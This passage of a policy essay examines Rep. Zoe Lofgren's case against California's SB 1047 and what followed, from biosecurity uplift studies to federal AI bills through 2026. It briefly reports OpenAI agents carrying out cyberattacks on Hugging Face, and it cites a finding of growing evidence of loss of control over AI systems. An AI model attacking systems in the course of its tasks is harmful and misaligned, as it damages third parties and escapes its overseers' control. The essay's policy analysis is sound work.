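Gandhi made this argument more directly, writing that waiting for "perfect information about risk" did not "hold water", especially as models grew more powerful. He cited social media as a precedent, saying that young activists had warned about it for years and lawmakers had let the damage happen first. He also pointed out that the bill asked only for reasonable care in testing and precautions, and that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI scientists, supported it. His case for early action is strongest where a harm would be irreversible and a test fairly cheap.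 But Lofgren had asked for a "sound evidentiary basis", which is a lower standard than perfect information, and Gandhi did not explain how much evidence should be enough. His claim that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons" also went beyond the controlled studies.

Wiener and Gandhi rejected the idea that California had to choose between distant and present dangers. Wiener said Congress often combines proposals in one large package, while California's legislature usually considers them one at a time. He said about 30 of the session's more than 50 AI bills were still moving, and he listed nine he supported. Three dealt with sexual deepfakes or digital replicas of the dead, three with election advertising and deception, two with labeling or detecting AI-generated content, and one with automated decisions. These bills address much of Lofgren's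 complaint about misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, but none covers environmental damage or lost jobs, the other two harms she had named.

### Lofgren and Eshoo's answer on risk

Lofgren's fullest argument about catastrophic risk is in the August 19 letter, which does not mention Wiener's reply but addresses the weapons he had raised. Lofgren and Eshoo proposed federal rules to control the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They added that "robust controls" already covered many physical threats, without saying which.

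This argument is sensible, because someone with perfect instructions for making a virus still needs materials, equipment and skill, and a rule about materials works whichever AI model the person has used. But physical controls would do little about cyberattacks on infrastructure or crimes committed by a poorly supervised AI system, which the bill also listed. Even for biological weapons, controls on materials could have worked alongside tests of models, and the two members gave no reason why the controls made the tests unnecessary.

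They also argued that California could not contain a model released elsewhere, so the bill would have "minimal effect" on people trying to build weapons.

This was true of developers with no ties to California, including many foreign ones. It was much less true of large American companies, which would have had to comply if they did business in the state, wherever they were based. The argument also applied only to open release. A California rule requiring a company to test a closed model, or protect it from theft, would not become useless because another company had published a different one. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the letter's warning that SB 1047 would push developers toward closed models, since the easier the law was to avoid, the less it would have discouraged open release. Both claims could be true only if the bill restrained some developers but not others, in which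 case it would have reduced dangerous releases without ending them.

Finally, Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the science was too unsettled for such a restrictive law. They relied partly on Emily Bender's testimony to the House science committee in October 2023, but did not say which of the bill's assumptions it contradicted. Their most specific example was a dispute over "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that researchers therefore cannot predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues responded in 2023 that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored the tests. Performance often improves smoothly under a score that gives partial credit.

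Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that this analysis had "debunked" the earlier claim. Even if it had, a model that acquires a dangerous ability gradually still has it. The dispute was about whether researchers can foresee an ability, and neither result supports dropping SB 1047's tests. If Schaeffer and colleagues were right, developers could anticipate dangerous abilities more easily, which would make the bill's testing rules more workable. If Wei and colleagues were right, developers would have more reason to test each large model before release.

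The letter was more persuasive in arguing that evaluations were immature and basic definitions were disputed. Wiener had already responded that the bill referred to standards that could evolve, and that a legislature waiting for complete clarity would never act.

### The evidence since 2024

After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to study frontier models and their risks. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. In their final report, published on June 17, 2025, they concluded that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks from novices "has grown", even since the group's March draft. They said the same of evidence for loss of control over AI systems, and wrote that companies' own reports showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". Senator Scott Wiener quoted the passage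 in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a 2025 press release for his next AI bill, so he had an interest in choosing it. But the governor who vetoed SB 1047 had appointed the group, and it endorsed no particular legislation.

Experiments since then have found large effects on computer-based tasks and much smaller ones in the laboratory. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on biology problems relevant to biosecurity as novices who had only the internet.

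*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks of summer 2025 in a real laboratory, working without human guidance on tasks that together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use the leading AI models, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it.

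That result gives Lofgren some support. High scores on biology tests had not turned into a significant advantage in the lab, which suggests that the evaluations were as underdeveloped as she had said. The result also supports her emphasis on the physical side of weapons. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis of the pooled results estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from a modest loss to a 2.6-fold gain.

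The models have also improved since the trial. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, today's leading models can give a user accurate instructions for producing live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. That is a far more serious capability than the early GPT-4 studies found, but the need for commercial DNA also shows why its suppliers are a useful place for the physical controls Lofgren wanted.

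Developers' own tests have produced mixed results. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection published *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either its model Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial involved no laboratory work, and the company acknowledged that it had few participants and one significant outlier, so the finding is weak evidence of safety. The comparison was meant to show how much Beam would add to the risk from models already in circulation, which is the question Kapoor and colleagues had posed. It also gives some support to Lofgren's point about models released elsewhere, since each one makes the next release look less dangerous.

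This evidence concerns what models can do or help people do, and none of the studies describes a biological attack carried out with AI. The biological research therefore does not meet Lofgren's standard if she requires harm that has already occurred. But if a measured capability that could lead to such harm is enough, the evidence is considerably stronger than it was when she wrote, and calling the risk merely hypothetical is harder to defend.

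The harms Lofgren wanted legislators to put first have since injured people. On January 14, 2026, at a House subcommittee hearing on the Trump administration's AI plan, Lofgren (2026) said that the chatbot Grok had recently generated thousands of nonconsensual sexual images, including child pornography, at users' request. She also cited "major instances" of chatbots encouraging users with mental health problems to kill themselves or others. She had warned about nonconsensual deepfakes in August 2024, and that part of her warning proved correct. SB 1047 would not have covered such cases unless they reached the scale of a critical harm. But California could have passed the bill and still legislated on them separately, as Wiener had told her it was doing.

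Her prepared statement did not mention biological weapons or other catastrophic risks. She criticized the administration for doing little about deepfakes and for trying to block state AI laws, and she said states should be encouraged to experiment while there was no federal framework. She still defended Newsom's vetoes, saying he had rejected some California bills, with the congressional delegation's support, because "they were not appropriate". She did not name SB 1047, but the description fits it.

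## Did inaction in Congress undercut her call for federal leadership?

Lofgren wanted Congress rather than California to regulate the largest AI models, and her critics replied that Congress was not doing so. By early December 2026, Congress had still imposed no safety requirements on the developers of those models, although members of both parties had proposed some.

### The case against waiting for Congress

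In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener wrote that apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He wrote that California had stepped in where Congress had failed to act on data privacy, social media and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. He said he admired Lofgren's work "in the face of massive institutional headwinds" and did not blame her personally.

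Wiener's claim about inaction in Congress was too broad. Lofgren's committee had handled the National Quantum Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, as FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) notes. But those laws mainly fund research and manufacturing. His claim was stronger for laws that impose requirements on technology companies.

Gandhi argued that members who thought this was a federal matter could pass their own law on the same risks and override California's. He urged them to work on that law instead of obstructing the state. On this view, SB 1047 would not have limited Congress, because it would have applied only until Congress replaced it.

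Americans for Responsible Innovation made a narrower request after the veto. In the extracts MacKenzie published, the group's president, Brad Carson, told the bill's congressional opponents that current and former employees of leading AI companies were asking for "right to warn" laws. He said restrictive nondisclosure agreements had kept staff from telling federal officials about risks. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quotes a letter from the same week in which the writer, apparently Carson, reminded members that they had cited "ongoing work in Congress and in federal agencies" as the alternative to California's bill.

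Lofgren could not easily refuse this request on the grounds she had given for opposing SB 1047. A whistleblower law does not require a reliable test for dangerous capabilities or affect open-weight models, and she had already said she supported the idea.

### Lofgren's argument for federal rules

Lofgren made her main defense of federal leadership in the August 19 letter. She and Eshoo wrote that they had protected California's privacy laws and its Clean Air Act exemptions from federal preemption. But they argued that states should defer when "the federal interest is substantial," as it was with SB 1047. They gave three reasons: the United States could lose its lead over China, Congress had to promote innovation as well as prevent harm, and only the federal government could negotiate international rules.

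The international point is a good reason for a federal role, particularly on weapons. But personal data also crosses borders, and privacy rules can also burden new companies, so these reasons do not clearly distinguish AI from the subjects on which the two members had defended California. On privacy and clean air, they had protected state rules from being overridden by federal ones. In August 2024 there was no federal law on frontier AI, and the letter asked California to defer instead to "federal legislative efforts", which might not produce one.

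Lofgren and Eshoo cited the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as evidence of those efforts. They credited it with leading to NIST's AI risk management framework and to federal programs studying AI risk. They had also worked to support testbeds at NIST and the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. They added that Congress and federal agencies were "contemplating additional rules and restrictions".

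None of the completed work they listed required a company to test a model, report an accident or hold back a dangerous release. NIST's framework is voluntary. The list therefore showed that Congress could pass laws about AI research, which Wiener had not disputed, but gave little evidence of whether it would regulate developers.

Lofgren thought AI safety tests were too immature to support legal duties, and federal research was one way to improve them. But she did not say what the research would have to achieve before the state could impose those duties, so California had no way to know how long to wait.

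Lofgren said in her statement on the veto, published by House Science Committee Democrats, that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", and there was some basis for this. According to Roll Call, President Biden's October 2023 executive order had directed several agencies to propose rules on bias and other harms from AI, and both chambers had bipartisan groups working on the subject. In the same article, Wiener said the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and blamed Congress's "continuing paralysis".

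Later events fit his account better. The House task force finished its work in December 2024 with guiding principles and recommendations, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from Rep. Hakeem Jeffries's office. StateScoop reported that the Senate group's roadmap "did not lead to any legislation". President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. By December 2025, Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was accusing Republicans of having "abandoned" the task force, according to MLex's *US House Democrats launch 2026 commission on AI and the 'innovation economy'* (2025).

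### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the Republican-led House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so it was not the federal leadership Lofgren had called for.

On June 5, Representative Doris Matsui led a group of California Democrats in writing to the Senate to oppose the AI moratorium in the reconciliation bill. Her office's *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025) gives the text of the letter but not the names of the other signers, so it does not establish whether Lofgren was one of them. The group argued that Congress could learn from state laws. They wrote, for example, that the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a new federal law on sharing real or AI-generated intimate images without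 consent, drew on five years of state efforts.

The Senate removed the moratorium by a vote of 99 to 1. Its supporters then tried to attach a version to the annual defense bill, and Matsui organized another letter. The full list of about 80 signers, published by Rep. Doris Matsui's office (2025) on November 26, does not include Lofgren, but it does include Pelosi, Khanna and Bera, who had also opposed SB 1047. Members miss such letters for many reasons, so her absence is weak evidence that she disagreed. Congress dropped that provision too, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from Senator Mike Moore's office.

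Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11 that threatened states regulating AI with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds. Lofgren responded the same day in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025). She called the order "not lawful" and said that if Trump wanted to deal with contradictory state laws, he could work with both parties in Congress to pass a federal standard. She complained that Republicans in Congress and the White House had been "missing in action" on AI legislation.

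She objected to the president overriding state laws by himself, but she did not oppose preemption by Congress or defend any particular state law. She had come to agree with Wiener and Gandhi that Congress was failing to act, although she blamed only the Republicans.

These fights complicate Gandhi's argument that Congress could simply replace a state law it disliked. Congress has the legal power to do so, but the 99–1 vote showed that few senators would cancel state protections without a replacement. Someone who thought SB 1047 was badly designed could reasonably have worried that Congress would never correct it.

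However, state laws seem to have increased the demand for federal ones. Tony Samp, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Roll Call after the veto that he expected a "growing chorus" of calls for federal legislation to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The November letter quoted OpenAI's praise for California's next AI safety law as a path "toward harmonization with the federal government". If companies want a single national standard partly because they face several state standards, a California law could have made Congress more likely to act.

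### SB 53 and whistleblower protection

That next law was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, another of Wiener's bills. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, according to his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to make developers accountable. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis, far less than under SB 1047.

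Lofgren had far less to object to in the substance of SB 53, which also kept the parts of SB 1047 she had praised. It protects whistleblowers, sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute and requires public reporting by developers.

But if Lofgren still believed that states should leave AI safety to Congress, she had reason to oppose SB 53 as well. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* described SB 53 as the country's first enforceable framework for the most advanced AI systems, adopted while the federal debate was stalled. Lofgren appears to have made no public statement on it, and she did not sign the November letter that called it "a common-sense framework". Taking a position would have shown whether she objected mainly to the design of SB 1047 or to any state regulation of frontier AI.

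Federal whistleblower protection, Carson's first request, has made less progress. As of December 2025, the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act had not become law. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) supported the bill but opposed trading it for preemption of state laws. Its signers reasoned that if Congress overrode those laws, employees would have few violations left to report. It is unclear whether Lofgren supports the bill, which was not among the ten AI bills her committee approved in June 2026.

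### The federal bills of 2026

The measures below differ mainly in whether they would put safety duties on the companies developing the largest models.

| Measure | Latest known stage | Safety duties on developers of the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act | Law since the start of 2021 | None |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Law since May 2025 | None; it deals with intimate images |
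| Ten House Science Committee bills | Approved by the committee, June 2026 | None; research, education, standards and voluntary guidance |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Reporting and outside audits, with civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, July 2026 | Disclosure of risks, independent safety reviews and incident reports |

Lofgren was most closely involved with the committee's ten bills, which it approved on June 25. One would make the federal AI center within NIST, formerly the AI Safety Institute, permanent in law, and another would do the same for the National AI Research Resource. Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, called the bills "smart and essential". She contributed the Workforce for AI Trust Act, which would support training for people who build trustworthy AI systems.

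Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes several of the other measures as voluntary. They would have NIST write guidelines on preparing federal data for AI training, develop resources for documenting models and run a program to track flaws in AI systems.

The federal alternative had developed slowly. Two years after the CalChamber coalition asked California to wait for the center's standards, the center still lacked a permanent legal basis, and Congress had given it at most $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Lofgren had argued that developers could not be regulated until the tests improved, but Congress was spending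 very little on improving them.

In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), published by her office, Lofgren said Republicans had voted down several Democratic priorities and kept others from being considered. Her examples were young people's exposure to AI, data centers and the role of community colleges. She did not mention safety duties for frontier developers.

Three weeks earlier, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released the draft Great American AI Act, which came much closer to what Gandhi had asked Congress to write. Samp, Tobey and colleagues write in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* that the draft includes reporting duties, mandatory third-party audits and whistleblower protections. In exchange, it would override state laws on AI development for three years. This had already brought Trahan "significant pushback", according to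 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the six members who released the draft. They include Scott Peters, who had signed the August 15 letter against SB 1047, but not Lofgren. The three co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer (2026), opposed the draft the same day in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, writing that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lofgren is an ex officio co-chair of that commission, according to Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), but she did not sign the statement. She seems not to have taken a public position on the draft, even though it offered the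 combination of federal rules and preemption that her 2024 argument pointed toward.

In July, Rep. Lori Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set "the first federal safety rules" for the most powerful AI systems, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), an announcement from Trahan's office. The announcement accompanied a September 16 letter in which ten members, not including Lofgren, urged House leaders to act after OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face. The members wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills the House could take up. The same day, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but that the process might not be quick.

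### Has Lofgren been consistent?

Lofgren has been consistent on who should set national rules for AI. She said in 2024 and again in 2025 that Congress should, and she rejected Trump's attempt to block state laws without Congress. Her opposition to SB 1047 did not commit her to letting a president punish every state that regulates AI.

Her views on what states should do in the meantime are harder to reconcile. In August 2024, when there was no federal framework, she wanted states to defer to Congress on the subjects SB 1047 covered. By January 2026 there was still no framework, but she wanted states to experiment until there was one.

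She could reconcile the two statements by saying that the first applied only to catastrophic risk and left states free to act on deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms. She could also say that the situation had changed, since the Biden administration had been working on AI rules and Trump was trying to stop states from making them. Either explanation would be reasonable, but she has not clearly given one. Her remark that the bills Newsom vetoed were "not appropriate" suggests that she judged each bill on its merits, whereas the August 19 letter treated the whole subject as one for Congress.

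### How much could a minority member do?

Lofgren could not have passed a federal AI law by herself. Republicans have controlled the House since January 2023, the year she became the senior Democrat on the science committee. The majority decides which bills advance, and it could limit what Democrats proposed. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said at the June markup that Republicans had threatened to pull a bill on data centers if she offered her amendment, Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume their ideas would be considered.

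Her committee is also poorly suited to regulating companies. It mainly oversees federal research, and companies are free to ignore NIST's guidance. Lofgren cited the committee's jurisdiction over AI when she objected to SB 1047, but that jurisdiction did not give her an easy way to pass an equivalent federal law.

Being in the minority does not fully explain Lofgren's record, because Trahan, who was also in the minority, wrote binding rules with a Republican partner, though she had to accept preemption in the first version. Lofgren's absence from any one letter or bill means little, but together these absences suggest that she has not been leading the effort to regulate frontier developers. Wiener's complaint also went back further than 2023. Democrats controlled the House from 2019 to the start of 2023, and also held the Senate and the presidency for the last two of those years, but Lofgren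 and Eshoo's Online Privacy Act did not become law then either.

Critics can make this argument without blaming her for Congress's inaction. She asked California to give up a bill its legislature was ready to pass and rely on a Congress whose agenda she did not control. Her limited power to bring about a federal law weakened her assurance that one was coming.

Lofgren may soon have more power over federal AI policy. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). In October, she was reported to be in line to lead the science committee if her party won (Daniel, 2026, *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress’ House Science Committee*). She announced her bid the day after the election, saying the country needed "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering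 innovation", but did not say what those regulations should require (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*).

She said her first priority would be to stop what she called Trump's politicization of science. She also told FedScoop that her three legislative priorities would be AI, quantum technology and fusion, though politics might make AI bills the hardest to pass. As chair, she could schedule hearings and votes on AI bills within her committee's jurisdiction. Any bill would still need to pass both chambers and get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
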